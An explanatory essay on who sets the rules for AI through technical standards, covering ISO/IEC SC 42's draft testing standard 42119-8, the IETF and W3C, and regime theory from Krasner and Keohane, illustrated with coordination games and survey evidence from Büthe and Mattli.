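# Open standards and who sets the rules for AI

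## What technical standards are, who writes them and what makes one open

A technical standard is a documented, repeatable rule for how to make, measure or run something. Standards fix the width of railway track, the size of a shipping container and the way a phone joins a Wi-Fi network. In artificial intelligence (AI), they cover matters such as how a company tests a model before release, what it records about the data used to build the model, and how one firm's software connects to another's. Most standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer makes them binding. When that happens, the people who wrote the standard have rule-setting power, the ability to decide the content of rules that others follow. In AI, much of this power lies with committees, consortia and companies that are little known outside the field.

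Experts disagree about how broadly to define "standard". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by Roberts and Ziosi that draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, gives two definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard narrowly, as a document for common and repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli include any rule that an expert body sets, formally or in practice, for the quality or performance of a product or procedure. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow definition because the wider one covers too many kinds of document for their purpose. The wider definition is more useful for understanding who sets the rules for AI, since much of how AI developers test models comes from outside the formal bodies.

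A standard is more exact than a principle, is meant for more than one organisation, and has no legal force of its own. Laws are enacted by legislatures and enforced by courts, but they can lack technical detail. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, but an engineer needs far more detail than the Act gives to build one. A principle such as "AI should be fair" is vaguer still, because it states an aim without a way to check it. Company policies can be very detailed, as the safety frameworks in which leading AI developers set out their tests and safeguards often are, but each binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. A standard's technical text is its specification if it is exact enough for someone who did not write it to build or test to it.

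Formal standards come from bodies that governments and trade law recognise. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors use to certify how an organisation manages its AI. Industry consortia write other standards. MLCommons, known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, maintains AILuminate, a benchmark that scores chatbots' answers across 12 kinds of hazard. A de facto standard is a specification that most of a market follows even though no formal body has approved it. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for linking models to outside tools and data, spread this way.

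Formal standards can also draw on a consortium's work. The consortium MLCommons reports that two documents in an ISO/IEC series on AI testing now refer to its benchmarks, which ISO's members did not write.

### One draft's path through ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. They run their AI work through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists an American chair and an ANSI committee manager, with working-group convenors from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and several other countries. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating national members and 25 observers.

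Companies have no vote, but their employees do much of the work as experts sent by national bodies. For example, an SC 42 proposal for guidance on the quality of generative AI's output lists a proposed project leader with an e-mail address at the engineering company ABB. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large technology firms placing experts in several national committees at once, which lets a firm try to influence several votes, since each country has one.

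Singapore's ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a good draft to follow because national bodies have published its steps. It covers how to test generative AI systems that take in text and produce text. The British body, BSI, published the text of the proposal on a web page titled *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, where it invited public comment. The proposers argue that organisations now test such systems inconsistently, so nobody can compare their results. They want common guidance on benchmarking, which scores a system against a fixed target, and on red teaming, in which testers attack it with prompts to find its failings. They exclude attacks that go beyond prompts, such as poisoning the training data, and do not set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts.

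National bodies first vote on whether to take on a project. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the Serbian standards body's catalogue, lists 10 June 2025 as the closing date of that ballot. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date and lists the German committee that follows it, which covers trustworthiness. A working group shared by SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, drafts the document. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of November 2024, both convenors of that group came from BSI.

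ISO gives every project a stage code, which makes progress easy to check:

| Code | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | National bodies vote on the proposal |
| 20 | A working group writes a draft |
| 30 | The committee comments on the draft |
| 40 | National bodies vote on a Draft International Standard |
| 50 | National bodies vote on the final draft |
| 60 | ISO publishes the document |

According to ISO (2026), at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote must approve a full International Standard at stage 40 and again at stage 50. ISO does not count abstentions and forbids proxy votes. If 40 bodies vote yes or no, 30 must approve the standard, so 11 can block it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain, which under this rule leaves the outcome to the members that vote.

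ISO can also change whose votes count. When two committees wrote a draft together, ISO used to base approval only on the votes of the lead committee's participating members. It now combines the members of all the committees involved and counts each country once.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is on a shorter route because ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, a class of document it uses where experts have not yet reached full technical consensus. Despite the name, a Technical Specification is not necessarily exact enough to test to, and the proposers of this one say it will contain no numbers. In ISO's list of SC 42 projects, Technical Specifications appear as committee drafts at stage 30 and as final drafts at stage 50, with none at stage 40. For example, ISO and IEC held the final ballot on Part 2 of the same series, an overview of AI testing, from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO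 published it that November.

Part 8 is still at an early stage. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release by two Singaporean government agencies, called it a "new international standard" on 20 April 2026, the day SC 42 opened a plenary meeting in Singapore with more than 250 experts. The ballot on the proposal had closed ten months earlier, and Part 8 is planned as a Technical Specification, which is not an International Standard. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with a note that a working group had prepared a draft. DIN's entry showed no further progress in July.

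Roberts and Ziosi put the normal development time of an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months. Counted from DIN's start date, that would mean publication between March 2027 and September 2028. The progress of the guidance on output quality with the ABB project leader suggests that the early end of that range is optimistic. Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590* dates the opening of that project's first ballot to 11 November 2024, and about 19 months later, in June 2026, ISO had it at the committee-comment stage.

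### Rough consensus and paid membership

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the core protocols of the internet, has no members or national delegations. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. The chairs of a working group judge whether a draft has reached "rough consensus" instead of putting it to a vote. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with each serious objection on its merits, though some objectors may remain unhappy. At meetings, participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal to help the chairs gauge support. A steering group then reviews and approves the text. A company should gain little by sending twenty employees to repeat one argument. However, the procedure relies heavily on the chairs' judgement and favours people with time for long e-mail threads.

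The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. Its members, which include companies and universities, pay an annual fee that varies with their size and country. In return, they can put staff into working groups, and each has one representative on the committee that reviews finished work. Outsiders can read and comment on drafts and join W3C's community groups for free, but those groups do not issue W3C standards.

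A small company that wants to comment on a draft standard would write to a mailing list at the IETF. At ISO, it would need to persuade its national standards body, and at W3C it could either pay to become a member or comment as a non-member.

### What "open" can mean

All of these organisations describe their work as open, and each has a case. They mean different things by it.

One sense of "open" concerns who may propose, draft and decide on a standard. The IETF is the most open in this sense. ISO is open less directly, since BSI let anyone comment on the 42119-8 proposal but only national bodies could vote on it.

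Standards bodies also differ in whether they charge for the text. The IETF and W3C publish their standards free of charge. ISO sells most of its own, and ISO (2025) lists Part 2 of the AI testing series at 159 Swiss francs. ISO makes some standards free to read, and in April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to do this for ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms of AI.

Patent and licence terms matter because a standard that anyone can read may still describe a method that somebody owns. W3C asks working group participants to license the patents that its standard needs without royalties. ISO and IEC ask for notice of relevant patents and let owners charge on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know of but does not require them to waive payment, so using an IETF standard can cost money even though the text is free and the IETF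 is fully open.

Openness also depends on working software, because a specification that only one company has managed to implement is open only in theory. Before the IETF raises a specification to its highest grade, it looks for at least two independent implementations that work together. For a testing standard, the equivalent is software that runs the tests, and the proposers of 42119-8 point to two open-source tools, Moonshot and Inspect.

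The last sense, change control, is the authority to approve new versions, and it is the easiest to overlook. A company can publish a specification for free, license it generously and supply working code, yet still decide alone what the next version contains. Others may copy and change the text, but a modified copy is of little use if the rest of the market follows the original. By contrast, ISO's members share control over changes to standards that most people must pay to read.

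A standard can thus be open in one sense and closed in another, so calling it "open" is not very informative without specifying how.

### Where rule-setting power lies

Between the first idea for a standard and its effect on a company there are six points at which somebody decides something for others.

1. **Choosing the topic.** The proposer of a project settles what the standard will cover and what it will leave alone. The proposers of 42119-8 left out attacks on training data, so a tester could follow the finished document to the letter and never look for one.

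2. **Drafting.** Members can amend a draft, but they start from somebody's words. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reported a claim by China's market regulator in November 2026 that the country leads the drafting of 29 basic AI standards at ISO and IEC. The figure shows who holds the pen, and says less about how much of each draft will survive the comments. Drafters also pass power on through what they leave blank. If 42119-8 sets no number of prompts, a benchmark maker, a regulator or the tester will choose one.

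3. **Approving.** At ISO this means national votes, at the IETF the judgement of chairs and a steering group. In a company that publishes its own specification it may mean one manager.

4. **Maintaining.** Whoever has change control decides when a standard catches up with the technology. ISO/IEC 22989 dates from 2022, and ISO's list shows two amendments in progress, the first of them on generative AI.

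5. **Giving legal or market force.** This power often belongs to someone who did not write the text: a legislature, a procurement office, a big customer. On 14 October 2026, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) records, the EU's Official Journal carried the reference of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Providers who apply it now benefit from a presumption that they meet the Act's requirements on quality management.

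6. **Assessing conformity.** Someone has to check whether a product or organisation meets the standard, and someone has to decide who is fit to check. Where the text is loose, the assessor's reading of it becomes the rule in practice.

One organisation can act at several of these points. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, wrote a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say in their press release that 42119-8 builds on that kit. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), an IMDA subsidiary will accredit AI testing firms and judge their competence against guidelines that include the same kit. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists an accreditation scheme among the measures that IMDA announced on 14 October. None of this is improper, and testing firms pay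 no accreditation fees. But Singapore, a small state with one vote in SC 42, can influence the topic, the draft and the checking, and the checking can begin before ISO publishes anything.

### Who works on what in late 2026

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** has the broadest programme, from terminology and data quality to risk management, testing and human oversight.
- **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21**, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. It takes over some ISO/IEC texts, but Roberts and Ziosi note that others proved inadequate for the Act.
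- **IEEE**, an international association of engineers, has published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, and has a project on evaluating large language models.
- **ITU**, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, concentrates on the use of AI inside networks.
- **The IETF** is working on how AI systems deal with websites. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes two of its groups: AIPREF, which is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI developers may train on their content, and Web Bot Auth, which is designing cryptographic proof of identity for automated visitors.
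- **W3C** develops the browser side, including an interface that lets a web page run AI models on the user's own device.
- **NIST**, the US government's measurement institute, writes voluntary guidance and prepares early "zero drafts" that it feeds into the formal bodies. In October 2026 it published ten practices, together with two US security agencies, for responding to incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced AI.

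How much these bodies' work overlaps depends on the subject. Flanagan finds less duplication between the IETF and W3C than one might expect, and the IETF's own groups divide the work finely. AIPREF, for example, leaves the authentication of crawlers to Web Bot Auth and does not try to enforce the preferences it records. More organizations work on testing and safety, where consortia and government AI safety institutes publish benchmarks and guidance that serve much the same purpose as formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said they were overwhelmed by the choice. Some of the companies with the most at stake have largely stayed away from the formal committees. The interviewees named OpenAI as one, and said such firms put their effort into the newer, faster institutions.

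## The case that open standards make cooperation cheaper

Writing a standard takes years of committee work, and nobody has to use the result, yet governments and companies pay for the work. Regime theory, a branch of international relations that took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, offers one explanation. It is about why states cooperate when there is no world government to make them. Much of the explanation is that agreements take time and money to negotiate, and states that already share some rules need less of both.

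### What a regime consists of

The usual definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) defines it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. He was thinking mainly of states as the actors. The table gives his meaning for each part and adds an AI example.

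| Part | Krasner's meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, causes and what is right | Testing a model before release can reveal dangers |
| Norms | Standards of behaviour, in terms of rights and obligations | Developers owe the public such a test |
| Rules | Specific instructions or prohibitions | Testers use a given set of prompts and score the answers in a given way |
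| Decision-making procedures | The usual ways of making and carrying out joint choices | ISO approves a standard if 75% of the votes cast are in favour |

A technical standard is a rule in this scheme. Krasner thought principles and norms mattered more than rules, because they define the regime. States can change their rules and stay in the same regime, but if they abandon its principles or norms, they have moved to a different regime or to none. So two governments can run the same test on chatbots without sharing a regime, for example if one wants to protect users from harm and the other wants to keep criticism of the state out of the answers.

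Krasner also distinguishes a regime from an agreement, which settles one matter, often once. A regime makes agreements easier to reach, and the states in it must be willing to give up some short-term advantage in the expectation that others will do the same later. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Krasner cites, would not call the limits that both sides observed in the Korean War a regime, because each side kept to them only as long as they suited it.

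### Keohane's argument

Robert Keohane (1982) began *The Demand for International Regimes* by asking why states would want a regime at all, since they have to negotiate it before they can use it to negotiate anything else. A government that wants lower tariffs could instead bargain over tariffs directly.

His answer builds on a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Keohane illustrates it in *After Hegemony*, published two years later, with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor dryers to protect itself. It is cheaper overall for the factory to act, and Coase showed that this can happen even if the law lets the factory pollute. Without anyone ordering them to, the laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to clean up, which would leave each of them $5,000 better off.

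Coase's result depends on three conditions: the law establishes who is liable for what, everyone has full information, and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane argued that international politics meets none of these conditions, so states will miss deals that would benefit all of them. In the laundry's case, the deal is worth $10,000 to the two sides together, so they would not pursue it if the lawyers and soot measurements needed to reach it cost $12,000. A regime is useful if it brings states closer to meeting at least one of the three conditions.

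Take the cost of bargaining. Keohane expects states to build a regime only if separate deals would cost more than the same deals within a regime plus the cost of building it. Suppose a separate deal costs *a*, a deal within the regime costs *r*, and the regime costs *F* to set up. With *n* deals, the regime is worthwhile if

*na* > *F* + *nr*, which is the same as *n* > *F* / (*a* − *r*).

If a deal costs 15 without a regime and 5 within one, and the regime costs 100 to set up, it starts to save money with the eleventh deal. States set up a negotiating forum, a vocabulary and procedures once, then use them for many deals. Keohane therefore expects more demand for regimes where many linked issues fall within one area, which he calls high "issue density". Each new deal there can interfere with earlier ones, and negotiators would rather check it against one set of rules than against every other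 deal.

Keohane considered information the most important part. He compared governments to buyers of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers less for both, so owners of good cars keep them, and sales that would have pleased both sides never happen. Governments likewise cannot be sure that a partner means to keep its promises or will be able to. A regime helps because members can judge past behaviour against its rules, its secretariat can give every member the same information, and officials who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are likely to do.

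The same reasoning explains how a regime can outlast the dominance of the state that built it. The United States had led the creation of the postwar trade and monetary regimes, yet these did not collapse at once when its dominance declined in the 1970s, although some scholars held that strong regimes need a dominant state, or hegemon. Keohane argues that regimes are hard to create and relatively easy to maintain. Members have already done the work of creating the existing one, so a replacement must be enough of an improvement to justify repeating that work. States may therefore stay in a regime even when all of them would prefer somewhat different rules.

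Susan Strange, whose objections Krasner reports, thought this gave regimes too much credit. She argued that they are easily upset when bargaining power or national interests change, and that the word "regime" only hides the power behind them. History gives her some support, since the United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements on its own in August 1971. Keohane himself wrote in 1982 that nobody knew how far regimes could make up for the decline of a hegemon. He also warned against assuming that an institution exists because it is useful, since it may have arisen for another reason, and a different institution might have worked equally well.

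### Definitions and tests before a treaty

Suppose several governments want AI developers to report serious incidents, and want their regulators to share the reports. Their negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an AI system, what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity and what a report must contain. If engineers have already settled these points in a standard, the negotiators can concentrate on who must report and what happens to those who don't. Shared test methods would similarly help governments negotiate a treaty requiring safety tests.

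Treaties sometimes borrow standards. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, points out that the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards. He suggests that a future international AI agency could likewise adopt existing standards.

In Keohane's terms, a ready-made standard reduces the cost of bargaining and improves information. It does little about liability, because a test method does not determine who must pay when a system causes harm. Better information may be the larger benefit. A careful developer and a careless one can both call their models safe, and a regulator who cannot tell them apart will discount both claims. A common test lets the careful developer show the difference if the regulator can trust the reported results, which may require technical verification.

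### Ten report formats

A common format reduces the work of sharing reports. Suppose ten jurisdictions each have their own format for AI incident reports, and each wants to read the others' reports. Without a common format, every pair of jurisdictions needs a mapping, which is a set of instructions for converting reports between their two formats in both directions. That takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 mappings. If each jurisdiction instead maps its format to a common one, ten are enough.

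| Jurisdictions | Mappings between every pair | Mappings to a common format |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

A common format saves no work for two or three jurisdictions. From four onwards, the saving grows quickly, because the number of pairwise mappings it replaces rises roughly with the square of the number of jurisdictions. Changes also take less work. If one of ten jurisdictions revises its own format, it has to update one mapping instead of nine, and an eleventh can join by writing one mapping instead of ten.

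A common format also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write it, so it is only worthwhile if this takes less work than the 35 mappings it saves. Reports now go through two conversions instead of one, and any information the format has no place for is lost. If one country records near misses and the format has no field for them, the other nine will never see them. When the format changes, all ten jurisdictions have to update their mappings, so control over those changes is valuable.

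### Two governments and two formats

The mapping example assumes that the jurisdictions have agreed on a common format. A simple game shows why they might. Two governments each choose format A or format B. If they choose the same one, each gets a benefit of 4. Otherwise, each gets nothing. The first number in each cell is the first government's benefit.

| | Second government chooses A | Second government chooses B |
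|---|---|---|
| First government chooses A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| First government chooses B | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, because the players' interests coincide completely. The only difficulty is that two outcomes are good and neither government knows which the other expects. If both choose at random, they match half the time and get 2 on average. If a standards body publishes format A and both expect the other to follow it, they get 4.

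Once both governments use format A, neither gains by switching to B alone, because its benefit would fall from 4 to 0. The standard therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. Keohane's example is commuters who meet under the clock at Grand Central Station in New York. The clock need not be the best place to meet, as long as each commuter expects the others to go there. Similarly, format A need not be better than format B. But both governments have to know about it, which is one reason to publish a standard free of charge.

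A published standard saves much more effort for hundreds of regulators and companies that have to make the same choice than for two governments, which could also settle the matter by phone. Most of those regulators and companies will never speak to each other.

### Cheaper entry for small states and firms

A newcomer to a market or a negotiation has to pay for the text of the relevant standards, licences for any patents they involve, software that implements them, and staff who understand them. Each sense of "open" reduces a different one of these costs. The text is usually the smallest. Twenty documents at the price of ISO's overview of AI testing would cost 3,180 Swiss francs, a noticeable but affordable amount for a start-up. Royalty-free patents and free testing software could save it much more.

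A single open standard should help small states and firms more, in proportion to their size, than large ones. Large states and firms have the lawyers and engineers to deal with many different rules, and can spread the expense over many customers or negotiations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists lower barriers for new entrants as one purpose of making countries' rules consistent. The report was written for a Montreal AI centre with money from Google's philanthropic arm.

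Cheaper entry could also let more people propose and contest rules. If a university laboratory or small regulator can read a test method and run the code, it can show that the test misses a hazard. If the method were secret, outsiders would have to trust its owner. At the IETF, even a lone objector should get an answer. Small states can also propose standards, as Singapore did with ISO guidance on testing generative AI.

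However, Singapore is a wealthy state with a specialised digital regulator, so its success is weak evidence of what poorer countries can do. An open standard that is free to read should make entry cheaper, but it does not reduce the main expense of taking part, which is skilled staff time over several years. The cost of proving compliance also remains, and it can be high. Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per facility.

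### Cihon's case for AI standards

In his report, Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early and detailed case for international AI standards. He argued that existing standards bodies could spread good practice, help competing states and laboratories trust each other, and make AI development more efficient. Governments would not need to wait for a new institution, because ISO and IEC already had procedures for reaching agreement among experts. Laws, purchasing rules and trade agreements could then extend the resulting standards worldwide.

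His argument about trust resembles Keohane's about information. An AI laboratory may have good reasons to withhold some details of its most capable systems, since others could misuse them. If it publicly commits to a safety standard, outsiders learn something about how the laboratory works without seeing the systems themselves. Competitors and governments would then have a shared framework for further agreements.

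Cihon gives the protection of the ozone layer as a precedent. The Vienna Convention set up a framework, and governments later added the far more demanding Montreal Protocol. But the Vienna Convention was a treaty between governments, so the precedent supports starting with a modest agreement more than it supports the idea that engineers' standards lead to treaties. Cihon describes another cause of the ozone agreement. After the United States had restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the American chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same restrictions.

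Cihon's evidence that standards can spread is stronger. In 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 for ISO 14001, on environmental management. These figures show that many firms will pay to follow a voluntary standard, but they don't measure how much safer or cleaner the firms became. Cihon says that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

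Cihon also admits that many safety standards are "enforced" standards, which a firm could profit by ignoring, rather than "network" standards, which each user wants to follow because others do. The format game describes network standards. Enforced standards need an outside party, such as a regulator or a large customer, to enforce them. He thought the market would do least for safety in basic research, because that work is so far from any sale. World Trade Organization rules require governments to use international standards in their technical regulations, but the rules cover only products and related processes, so they would not reach basic research either.

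He also worried that most leading AI developers were absent. Only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. He urged the others to join before AI standards became as political as 5G, where American officials feared that China would gain influence over the standard.

### What has happened since 2019

The formal standards bodies have produced much of what Cihon hoped for. When he wrote, SC 42's group on trustworthiness was still drafting three technical reports. ISO and IEC have since published ISO/IEC 42001 and begun their series on AI testing. OpenAI's absence from the committees suggests that participation by leading developers has improved less.

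Europe is the clearest test of whether standards help bring about binding rules, and there the rules mostly came first. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The first harmonised standard under the Act followed 31 months later. The ISO and IEC documents that the Europeans could reuse saved them some work but did not prevent this long delay.

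The United States offers a small example of the persistence that Keohane described. Faveri and colleagues recount that President Biden's executive order on AI directed NIST to develop guidelines for safe AI, and that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. NIST has still continued its work on AI standards. This is weak evidence for the theory, because NIST is a national agency that its government still funds, but it does suggest that technical work can continue after the policy that encouraged it has ended.

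The number of standards is the problem that has grown most. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that firms do not know which standards and frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

### Several bodies at once

Keohane wrote mostly about regimes with a central organisation, such as the one for world trade, but AI has no such organisation. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) call the emerging governance of AI a regime complex, a set of diverse and partly overlapping arrangements without a clear hierarchy. They count 154 initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations in a Council of Europe inventory.

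In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed a single agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Carnegie Endowment observes that the search for one body had faded within a year, and argues that AI is better suited to a regime complex, in which different bodies can make progress on different problems at the same time. Governments can choose the members to suit the problem, with nearly every country in one forum and a few like-minded ones in another. They can also begin with non-binding rules instead of waiting years for a treaty. Standards bodies already work somewhat like this. For example, the IETF can decide how websites should signal their wishes to AI crawlers without waiting for ISO to finish its guidance on testing.

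But the savings in Keohane's theory depend on members using the same rules, so they shrink as the number of competing sets of rules grows. In the earlier example, ten jurisdictions needed ten mappings to one common format. If five bodies publish rival common formats and each jurisdiction has to report in all of them, that takes 50 mappings, more than the 45 needed with no common format. The bodies could reduce the total to 20 by agreeing on conversions among their formats, with one conversion for each of the ten pairs of formats and one mapping for each jurisdiction.

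Overlapping bodies also make bargaining harder, as Keohane anticipated. Within one regime, a government can give way on one issue in return for a concession on another. Trading concessions between organisations is much harder because different officials usually deal with each. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that it encourages forum shopping, in which a government dissatisfied with one body takes its proposal to another or sets up a rival. To reduce this incoherence, it proposes that countries negotiate shared principles and norms. Technical standards do not supply those parts of a regime.

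*After Hegemony* also warns that bargaining can be too easy. When more than two parties can bargain without expense or effort, there may always be some group that could do better by breaking away and making a new deal, so no agreement lasts. Something similar could happen with standards if publishing a new specification takes almost no money or effort, because every group that loses an argument could then publish its own.

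### Where lower costs do not help

The format game assumed that governments care about their own benefit. Krasner notes that regimes cannot matter if states care only about the gap between themselves and others. In that case, neither government would prefer a shared format that gives both 4 to a mismatch that gives both 0, because the gap is zero either way. This attitude is most likely in military uses of AI. Most civilian standards should be easier to agree on, but a government that sees AI mainly as a race may be reluctant to adopt even a format that would help it.

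A standard can also keep everyone on a poor choice. Suppose researchers improve format B, so that each government would get 5 if both used it. Neither will switch alone, because it would get 0 instead of 4 until the other followed. This is a serious risk in AI, where test methods become outdated quickly. Regular revisions can help, and so can announcing a date for everyone to switch.

In the game, neither government minded which format they shared. Real governments would often each prefer their own, perhaps because their companies already use it, and the gains from agreement would then be unequal. Easier negotiation helps such governments find out what the options are and what the other side would accept. They must still choose between those options, and Keohane accepted that the preferences of powerful states would count for more.

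Cheating is a different problem. A developer that promises to run an expensive safety test may save money by skipping it while its competitors keep their word. Keohane recognised that parties in this position need assurance about each other, and that states must impose any penalties themselves because a regime cannot. A precise standard still helps because it lets everyone recognise a breach. If the rule only requires developers to test "adequately", a developer that skips half the tests can claim to have complied.

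## The case that standards serve the strongest states

Governments that want a common format may each want it to be their own. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that such disputes had shaped international communications more than the obstacles to bargaining that Keohane emphasised. He examined broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). States in these fields had mostly disagreed about which of several mutually beneficial deals to make, rather than failing to reach one, and the more powerful states tended to get the deal they preferred.

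### Two formats with unequal gains

Suppose companies in the stronger of two countries already use format A, and companies in the weaker country use format B. Each government gets 5 if both adopt the format its own companies use. It gets 2 if both adopt the other format, because its companies then have to rewrite their software. Both governments still get nothing if they adopt different formats. The first number in each cell is the benefit to the stronger country's government.

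| | Weaker government chooses A | Weaker government chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger government chooses A | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stronger government chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

Both matches lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Moving from A to B gives the weaker government 3 more and the stronger one 3 less. Easier negotiation would not settle the choice, and neither would better information, since both governments already know everything in the table. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) draws on the same kind of game, called the Battle of the Sexes after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

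The weaker government accepts A because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing. It also does better by giving in than by holding out. Suppose each government insists on its own format five times in seven, the rate at which neither can gain by insisting more or less often. Their formats then match in only 20 cases out of 49, and each government gets about 1.4 on average, less than the 2 the weaker one gets by accepting A. So a government can join a standard voluntarily, benefit from it and still have good reason to resent the terms.

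The stronger government can get A by moving first. If it writes A into its laws and everyone knows it will not reverse the decision, the weaker government must choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. The weaker government could do the same with B if it acted sooner, so moving first favors the stronger government only when strength helps it act early, for example because it can pay for more engineers.

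A larger home market gives the stronger government an advantage even if both governments choose at the same time. Suppose the stronger government's companies can earn 3 at home when the formats do not match. If the weaker government chooses A, the stronger one gets 5 from A and 3 from B, and if the weaker government chooses B, the stronger one gets 3 from A and 2 from B. The stronger government will therefore choose A in either case. The weaker government can work this out, so it chooses A as well, without being threatened. This holds only if the home market is worth more than the 2 that the stronger government would get by joining on B.

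Strong states can also tie the choice to something else, such as a trade deal or, in AI, licences to buy advanced chips. The weaker government would prefer A if the offer were worth more than 3 to it.

Krasner's cases suggest that power affects both whether common rules exist and what they contain. States formed no regime for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form regimes for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could settle the disputes alone. The principles and rules of those regimes later changed with the balance of national power.

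### Why Europe did better than America at ISO

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) found that American and European companies did not expect to gain equally from international standards. A theory based on state power would predict about equal gains, because the United States and Europe have roughly equal economic power. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and received 1,385 responses from five manufacturing industries. Among European firms that answered the question, 93% wanted standards to be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. Most firms on both sides expected the shift to international standard-setting to continue.

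Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how well each side's domestic institutions fit those of ISO and IEC. The content of an ISO standard becomes harder to change at each stage, so a firm needs to hear about a project early. An objection also carries more weight if the whole country supports it. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes news to firms and works out one national position. In the United States, about 300 trade associations and 130 professional societies write product standards. They compete with one another and share news from ISO only with their own members.

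The survey answers mostly fit this explanation:

| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Typically hear of a new ISO or IEC standard at the planning stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry | under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to act for them | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Often ask a government department to act for them | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Because firms rarely turned to their governments, Büthe and Mattli conclude that state power is "at best a poor substitute" for institutions that fit. A defender of Krasner could answer that a large market has influence even when firms don't ask their governments for help. Büthe and Mattli tested a version of this argument. If ISO wrote down what the biggest firms already did, its first drafts should have been close to American practice, but American firms reported differences between the drafts and their own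 practice more often than European firms did.

Mattli and Büthe's comparison with finance is stronger evidence. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they report that American interests tend to prevail in international financial rules, where American institutions are well organised to hear of drafts early and present a single position. European interests tend to prevail in product standards. The overall balance of power between the United States and Europe is the same in both fields, so it cannot explain why each side wins in one of them. Mattli and Büthe call the role of fit between domestic systems and international rule-making "largely accidental", because countries built their domestic systems long before international standards mattered so much.

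This evidence is seriously limited as an answer to Krasner because it compares rich countries only with one another. Büthe and Mattli themselves expect money and technical expertise to vary with economic development, and firms and standards bodies from advanced economies to play a much greater role than those from developing ones. Domestic organisation may therefore explain which countries prevail only among those wealthy enough to take part.

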